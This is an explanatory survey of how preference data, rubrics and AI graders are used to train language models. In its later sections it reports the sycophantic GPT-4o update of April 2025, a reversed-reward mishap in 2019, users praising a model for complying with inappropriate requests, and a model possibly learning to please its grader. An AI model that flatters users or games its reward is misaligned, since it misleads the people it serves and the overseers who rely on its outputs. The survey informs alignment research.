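Bai and colleagues had raters grade the strength of their preferences. They then removed the pairs with the weakest grade and recorded only which option won in the rest, treating all those preferences as equally strong. They didn't explain why, and rater burden can't be the reason, because the raters had already done the grading.

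Meta also collected graded comparisons for its Llama 2 chatbot, but it used the grades in training. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe how raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and marked how much better their choice was on a four-level scale. The training method then required a larger gap between the two answers' reward scores when the preference was stronger. The researchers chose comparisons mainly to get the widest possible variety of prompts. They may have reasoned that raters who spend less time on each judgement can write more prompts, but they do not say so.

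### Agreement depended on more than the format

These projects' agreement figures are hard to compare because two people choosing at random agree half the time when there are two options but only a quarter of the time when there are four. Assuming raters chose every option equally often, the table converts the figures to kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Project | Who agreed | Agreement | Kappa |
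|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, four options | Researchers with one another | 61–62% | 0.48–0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, four options | Researchers with raters | 38–44% | 0.17–0.25 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, two options | Researchers with one another | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, two options | Researchers with raters | 77% | 0.54 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, rankings | Raters with one another | 73% | 0.45 |
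| Bai and colleagues, two options | Researchers with raters | 63% | 0.26 |

Kaufmann and colleagues give the 2019 agreement between researchers and raters as 38% and 46%, the figures in the original paper's main text. That paper's appendix lists the same figures as agreement between raters, and gives 44% and 38% for agreement between researchers and raters. The table uses the appendix figures.

Researchers agreed with each other about equally well in 2019 and 2020, while raters' agreement with researchers more than doubled on this scale. By 2020, OpenAI was training raters, answering their questions in a shared chat room, giving them regular feedback and dismissing the weakest. Anthropic did not select raters for agreement, and its agreement figure is much lower. Open conversations are probably harder to judge than short summaries, so training and supervision may not explain the whole difference.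 Both projects asked raters to compare two outputs, so a simple format doesn't guarantee consistent judgements.

### Recent practice

There is much less evidence about current models. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. Lambert says the largest recent public releases of such data are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, one of which Wang and colleagues used to compare label formats.

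Lambert reports in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture based on the same book, that almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to a winner and a loser and keeps ratings as supplementary data. He calls pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law". Marked passages and written criticism give a richer signal, but he considers them harder to collect and says developers rarely use them extensively.

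Developers also have to fit new data into their existing systems. Lambert describes a fairly small contract that costs about $500,000, under which a data company delivers weekly batches for six weeks. The customer may have to discard much of the early data because of quality problems. Data that doesn't fit the customer's training software can go out of date before anyone uses it, since developers want judgements of their latest model's answers. Such a customer has good reason to order ordinary comparisons, even if raters would be happy to write comments.

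### Burden against the other explanations

| Project | What raters did | Main reason given for the format | What the researchers link to time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Chose between two clips | Comparisons are more consistent than scores | The length of the clips |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Picked the best of four texts | Scores differed between raters, drifted and were hard to check | Showing four options |
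| Stiennon and colleagues | Compared two summaries | Earlier research supported comparisons | One rater for most pairs |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranked four to nine answers | Faster collection | Ranking, and one rater for most comparisons |
| Bai and colleagues | Chose between two replies | An intuitive, familiar task | Light checking of labels |
| Touvron and colleagues | Compared two replies | More varied prompts | Nothing directly |

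Only the InstructGPT researchers say they chose a format for its speed, and they were choosing between ways of collecting comparisons. None of the six projects reports rejecting written comments or marked passages because they would take raters too long, so that explanation is only a plausible inference.

The strongest rival explanation is that people use number scales differently. It is also the best documented, because Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings and found specific problems with them. But it overlaps with burden, since people may score inconsistently partly because scoring is mentally demanding. A researcher who calls comparisons "easier" could therefore mean that they take less effort or that they avoid differences in how people use scales.

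The Bradley-Terry model makes comparisons convenient, but developers didn't have to use them. Ziegler and colleagues extended the formula to a choice among four texts, and Wang and colleagues trained a good reward model directly on ratings. The mathematics is an even weaker explanation for why Anthropic ignored the strength of preferences, since Meta found a way to include it a year later.

Developers collect comparisons partly because they copied earlier projects. Paul Christiano worked on all four of the OpenAI papers in the table, while Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on the first two and on Anthropic's. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) adopted quality checks from the 2020 summarisation project. But while OpenAI's researchers kept the idea of judging outputs against each other, they redesigned the task each time, from two clips to four texts, then to a graded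 comparison and a ranking of up to nine answers.

### Projects that asked for more

Some developers collected richer feedback. Google's LaMDA project used ratings of individual answers instead of comparisons, according to Bai and colleagues. For the HelpSteer data, Nvidia collected ratings, graded preferences and written reasons from its raters.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) had raters judge helpfulness and safety separately. For comparison, it also collected single overall preferences for answers from the project's first round. Raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% on the overall preference. By the formula in the theory section, the two labels together carry about 0.55 bits and the single label 0.18. If the two questions are unrelated and the raters' errors independent, separate questions would be worth asking unless they took three times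 as long as the single one. With separate questions, raters also agreed more with the researchers, and the trained model became more helpful.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested that more detailed feedback might be easier to give consistently. A rater comparing two flawed summaries has to decide whether an omission is worse than a clumsy sentence. If raters described a problem or suggested a correction instead, two of them could name different problems and still accept each other's answers. Stiennon and colleagues also suggested corrections and explanations for future work. Neither group describes rater time as the obstacle to collecting such feedback.

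A mishap in the 2019 project shows why a channel for comments can be useful. A programming error reversed the reward, so the model learned to produce what raters liked least. Raters had been instructed to treat sexually explicit text as very bad, and soon the model wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested giving every rater a way to stop the process.

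### What users will give for free

Burden is a more convincing explanation for thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users come to a chatbot for help, and they can ignore any request for feedback or leave. A vote takes one click and needs no second answer for comparison. Developers can train directly on these votes using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Lambert says is designed for labels on single answers.

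Some products collect feedback without asking users to do extra work. Midjourney, an image generator, shows several pictures for each request, and according to Lambert, companies like it use people's selections for training. ChatGPT has sometimes shown two answers side by side, which requires more reading. In one of Lambert's examples, the answers were so similar that OpenAI would learn very little from a user's choice between them.

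A vote also depends on what the user knows. Someone who asks why calendars have leap years may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that wrongly calls 1900 a leap year, because they don't already know the rule. A paid rater could at least look it up. Users who vote may also differ from those who don't.

Users also give feedback in their replies, for example by writing "Could you label the y-axis?" after receiving a chart. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such replies in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* because asking users directly can be disruptive. They used two collections of real conversations: LMSYS, from a website where people test chatbots against each other, and WildChat, from a free service that people used for everyday tasks.

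The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback. They defined feedback broadly, counting a rephrased question or a request for more detail as negative feedback. Praise was rare. For LMSYS, they reused conversations that an earlier team had selected for containing feedback, so that sample can't show how common feedback is.

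Finding feedback automatically proved difficult. Two of the researchers agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (kappa 0.70), but GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36% of the feedback in the fully labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A developer with millions of conversations can't read them all, so errors like these would end up in the training data.

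Praise could also be misleading. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users praising the model for complying with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, some users were trying to get around the model's safety rules and used praise as encouragement. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would reward it for complying with such requests.

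Complaints often explain what went wrong, but using them to rewrite an answer does not reliably produce one that an automatic reward model prefers. In one study, a stronger model wrote two replacements for each answer that had drawn a complaint, one based only on the user's request and one that also used the complaint. For LMSYS, the reward model preferred the complaint-based version only 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't. Complaints often add a wish that was missing from the original request, so an answer that meets it may look odd as a reply to that request alone. The users did not judge the new answers, and might have preferred the ones based on their complaints.

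Training on the content of complaints helped on a test with short questions written by researchers but not on one with longer, more complex requests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the problem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

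The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI considers these votes useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it acknowledges that they can favour agreeable answers. It believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Using votes was only one of several changes. OpenAI had also tried to make better use of users' feedback and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and had added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company thinks that together they may have caused the sycophancy. It saw some cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

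A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to blame any one change. Suppose the original training scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below an honest one, and three changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.2 points. One or two changes would leave the honest answer ahead, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, so removing any one would fix the problem. To measure the effect of the votes, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them, and it reports no such experiment in its account. Even that experiment would not show whether the problem was that votes are coarse or that users like flattery, because users who like flattery might also praise it in a detailed comment.

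Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. A small number of users also tried the new model and seemed to like it. This trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because users who enjoy being agreed with will approve of a sycophantic model in a trial just as they do when they vote. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, which it later called the wrong decision.

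## Replacing human judgement with written rubrics and AI graders

Developers can also save raters' time by having an AI model judge the outputs. In the simplest version, the model reads two answers and picks the better one, as a rater would. In a newer version, people list what a good answer should contain, and a model checks thousands of answers against the list. Most of the human effort then goes into writing the criteria instead of judging each answer.

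### What an AI label cost in 2023

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that, at 2023 prices, comparing two summaries of a Reddit post would cost $0.67 with a human rater and $0.06 with an AI.

For the human figure, the researchers used the price of Google's labelling service, about $0.11 for every 50 words, and an average of 304 words for a post and its two summaries. At $15 an hour, $0.67 would pay for 2.7 minutes of work, which is plausible for this task. For the AI figure, they used OpenAI's prices for GPT-4, which charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that it read and $0.06 per 1,000 that it wrote. Each comparison took 830 tokens of input and 61 of explanation, and the model made it twice:

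$$2\times\left(\frac{830}{1000}\times 0.03+\frac{61}{1000}\times 0.06\right)\approx 0.057$$

The second run showed the summaries in the opposite order, because models tend to favour one position. Even the largest model in the study picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%.

The researchers say they left out the costs of training raters, paying experts more and setting up AI labelling. They also tested their prompts against thousands of comparisons that people had already made, so the cheap AI labels relied on earlier human work.

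The AI labels worked well for training. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from the original model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. When people compared the two trained models directly, the result was a tie. In a test of harmlessness, 88% of answers from the model trained on AI labels were harmless, compared with 76% from the model trained on human labels.

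### From a list of criteria to a reward

An AI comparison still records only which answer won. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed method developed at the data company Scale AI.

1. An expert or a language model writes a rubric for each prompt. In the main experiments, OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, based on a reference answer.
2. The writer labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
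3. The model in training writes 16 answers to the prompt.
4. A second model, the grader, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
5. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total weight.
6. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward in step 5 is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of a criterion and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Here is how the two leap-year answers might score on an invented rubric.

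| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that a year lasts about 365 and a quarter days | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Describes the rule for century years | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Explains how the seasons would drift | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Gives no false examples | 0.9 | Met | Not met |
| **Reward** | | **0.66** | **0.69** |

The grader made no mistakes, but B wins despite its false claim about 1900. A would win if the last criterion had a weight above 1.0. It would also win if the second criterion required a correct example, because B would then fail that criterion too and score 0.45. The rubric's writer decides how much the false sentence matters, usually before seeing the answers, whereas in a comparison the rater decides.

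In some schemes, the criterion describes the fault itself and has a negative weight. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards an answer for avoiding such faults, so A and B would get the same scores as they do here.

### What a verdict costs now

Rao and Callison-Burch (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026) tested several AI models on a set of 5,003 verdicts, each on a single criterion. Three fast, fairly cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek each cost between about $1.80 and $20 for the whole set, or $0.0004 to $0.004 per verdict. A "decision model", which gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, cost about six cents for the same set.

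Scoring two answers on ten criteria takes 20 verdicts, which would cost between about $0.007 and $0.08 with the three language models. The top of that range is higher than the 2023 estimate for a plain AI comparison, but developers can get much more detail for roughly the old price, or pay less by giving the grader the whole rubric at once.

### Physicians' criteria and AI graders

OpenAI released a test called HealthBench in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it has 5,000 health conversations and rubrics written by physicians. An AI model, originally GPT-4.1, checks the answers against the rubrics.

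To test such graders, OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met 34 general criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 of these judgements and disagreed in 22.5% of cases. About 77% of the verdicts were "met", so physicians would agree by chance in about 65% of cases, and kappa would be only about 0.36. Experts can still disagree when a judgement is broken into yes-or-no criteria, as the German essay experiment also showed.

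Researchers usually report graders' agreement with physicians as a macro F1 score, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and is 1 for perfect agreement. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698, while physicians scored 0.672 against one another. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, physicians scored higher (0.728) than AI graders (0.667 to 0.674), but on only 52 overlapping conversations. AI graders therefore seem to agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another, but that level of agreement is fairly low.

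Gunjal and colleagues trained copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different rewards on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the grader did during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rated the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rated it against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Used an AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Used a physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
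| Used an AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone or a reference answer alone raised the score by about eight points, and using both raised it by 12. Physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics that an AI wrote from reference answers, so experts may help just as much by writing a good answer as by listing criteria.

In all three rubric versions, the grader read the criteria and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, much as Liu's trained examiners did with essays. This worked better overall than adding up weighted verdicts. Using the same general criteria for every prompt did worse, because they missed what each question required.

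The gains on HealthBench may be partly specific to the grader, because GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during both training and testing. The model could have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. But grader bias has little room to affect scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and rubric training improved accuracy there too, by up to 7% compared with training on plain ratings.

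Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks in subjects with definite answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. It also describes a project in which combining rubrics for open questions with automatic checks for closed ones worked better than either alone.

### Halo effects in AI graders

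In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 language models much as testing organisations examine human raters. The models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian exam, and most also scored 1,400 English essays. The 12 did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

Sunkavalli measured the halo effect as the correlation between a rater's separate scores after accounting for essay quality and the rater's strictness. On one set of English essays, the median for the AI graders was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained people. On another set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for AI graders and people, had suggested that the AI graders' halo effect might be larger, so Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

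Asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved the halo effect in the cheaper models, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. This remedy is much more practical for AI graders than for people, who would have to reread every essay for each score.

It might also help to instruct the grader not to give every quality the same score unless it can justify doing so, as the prompt in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) does. However, this rule could push a grader to invent differences in an essay that is equally good on every quality.

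### Scale length and sample answers

The length of the scale also affects how closely AI graders agree with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the most agreement on a scale from 0 to 5 and the least on one from 0 to 10, with 0 to 100 in between. The people were very consistent with one another, and so were the models, so the two groups probably used the numbers differently. The 0 to 5 scale has six levels, close to the four or five that seem sufficient for essays. But the longest scale was not the worst, so reducing the number of levels won't always help.

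Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that showing a grader sample answers helped on some tasks but not others, and their default prompt for judging summaries contained none.

Scored samples are more clearly useful for correcting a grader's strictness. In Sunkavalli's study, the strictest model scored the Portuguese essays 189 points below the human scores on a 1,000-point scale, while the most lenient scored them 30 points above. The models' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who checked only the correlation would have missed the difference. Estimating each model's average error from 10 human-scored essays and subtracting it reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160.

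The remaining error could still matter a great deal to a pupil. With a pass mark of 600, one strict model wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After correction with 100 samples, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

A strict grader does less harm in training than in an exam, because training compares the rewards of answers to the same prompt. But a grader that is strict only towards short answers would still teach the model to write longer ones.

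AI graders don't get tired, but their standards can change suddenly when a company updates the model. Essay scores fell by 133 points between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Sunkavalli estimates that rescoring the same 20 essays would usually detect four of the five version changes in the study. Exam boards similarly rescore old responses to detect rater drift.

### Errors that AI graders share

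According to Sunkavalli, averaging several scores from the same model makes the result more stable but not more accurate. Using different models doesn't help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how the three language models had answered where the decision model made its most confident errors on seven sets of graded criteria. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. Combining the models' votes was never clearly better than using the most accurate model alone.

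Some of these errors may come from conventions that human raters learned but the written criteria left out. On a set of essays by English learners, human raters gave one of the top two levels in 36% of cases, while the first decision model and the language models did so in at most 4%. A second decision model came much closer to the human scores. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest testing whether sample essays for each level would fix the problem.

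### How Texas moved exam scoring to machines

Texas has replaced much of its human exam scoring. In 2023, it redesigned its school tests, known as STAAR, to include six to seven times as many written answers, according to The Austin Chronicle. The Texas Education Agency said scoring them all by hand would require four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15–20 million a year.

Since December 2023, a computer program has given the first score to every English-language written answer on Texas's STAAR tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that developers train the program for each question on answers that people have already scored. The program sends at least a quarter of the new answers to human scorers, whose scores replace its own. People still score all the Spanish tests.

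The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers from the reading and writing tests. The table combines its figures for short answers and essays.

| Why a person scored the answer | Number of answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| The program had low confidence in its score | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| The answer was unusual | 222,471 | 2.3% |
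| **Total** | **2,737,524** | **28.2%** |

Two-thirds of the answers that people scored were ones the program had flagged as uncertain or unusual. The scorers had far less to read in total, but a typical answer they scored was probably harder than before.

The program agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. On one fourth-grade reading question in the random sample, two people gave the same score 68% of the time, and the program matched the human score 72% of the time. A program can agree with people this well because it learns from many people's scores, which averages out some of their individual errors.

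An agency representative told The Austin Chronicle that the state hired roughly 15,000 scorers in 2023 and almost 10,000 fewer in 2024, for a net saving of about $9.8 million. At the launch, The Texas Tribune (2024) had reported that the number of scorers would fall from about 6,000 to under 2,000. The totals conflict, but both reports imply a cut of about two-thirds.

### Zeros, rescores and a lawsuit

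Complaints began with the first round of machine scoring. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, reported that about eight in ten answers on one English exam got zero, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people did all the scoring. The agency replied that many autumn candidates were retaking the test after failing it, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

Some school districts sued and lost. In July 2025, the court accepted experts' evidence that the scoring was reliable, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The judge added that a higher score from a human showed that the person and the program disagreed, but not which was right.

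Texas schools can ask for a person to rescore a STAAR test. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. More than 13,300 scores went up in 2026, equal to about 21% of the number of requests.

Ordinary disagreement could explain much of this. The agency never lowers a score after a review, so disagreement can change a score only by raising it. In the 2024 data, two people gave essays the same mark for ideas between 61% and 70% of the time, depending on the question. If the second person gave the higher mark in half the disagreements, a second reading would raise about 15–19% of the first person's marks, even with no program involved. People had also given 42% of the scores that rose on review in 2026, although they normally score only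 about a quarter of answers. This isn't a fair comparison of people and the program, because people get the borderline answers and schools choose which tests to submit.

The results for third-graders are much harder to explain by chance. In 2025, Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Across the state, about 70% of the submitted third-grade tests got higher scores. Such a large and one-sided change suggests that the program and the people who rescored the tests used different standards.

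The appeals also move some of the cost to schools. A review cost $50 in 2025 if the score stayed the same. At that price, the roughly 51,000 requests that did not raise a score in 2026 would cost about $2.6 million, more than a quarter of the net saving the agency reported for 2024.

### What is left for people to do

Someone still has to write the criteria or the reference answers, and this is cheap only if many answers share them. If an expert earning $100 an hour takes 15 minutes to write a rubric for one prompt, the rubric costs $25. If the model writes 16 answers to that prompt, the rubric costs $1.56 per answer, more than twice the 2023 price of a human comparison. If training returns to the prompt ten times, with 16 new answers each time, the cost falls to $0.16 per answer. A rubric for a Texas exam question costs far less per answer, because hundreds of thousands of pupils answer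 the question.

Experts also have to check the grader. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three chief physicians, a senior rank in China, independently graded answers to 159 items, and a fourth settled their disagreements. For *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians judged each case, and a further review resolved conflicts. A good check can support many thousands of automatic verdicts, but developers may need to repeat it for a new language, a new kind of criterion or an updated grader.

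Rubrics and AI graders reduce the number of human judgements but leave the most demanding ones to people, often specialists. This saves money for a developer who would otherwise hire thousands of raters, but it doesn't necessarily make the work less tiring for those who remain. A physician who spends a day settling other physicians' disagreements sees none of the easy cases that would normally come between the hard ones.

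People also have to notice problems that no criterion covers. Under the leap-year rubric, a correct answer that insulted the user would get full marks. A criterion against flattery could have helped OpenAI catch the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update, but someone would first have had to recognise that flattery was worth testing for.
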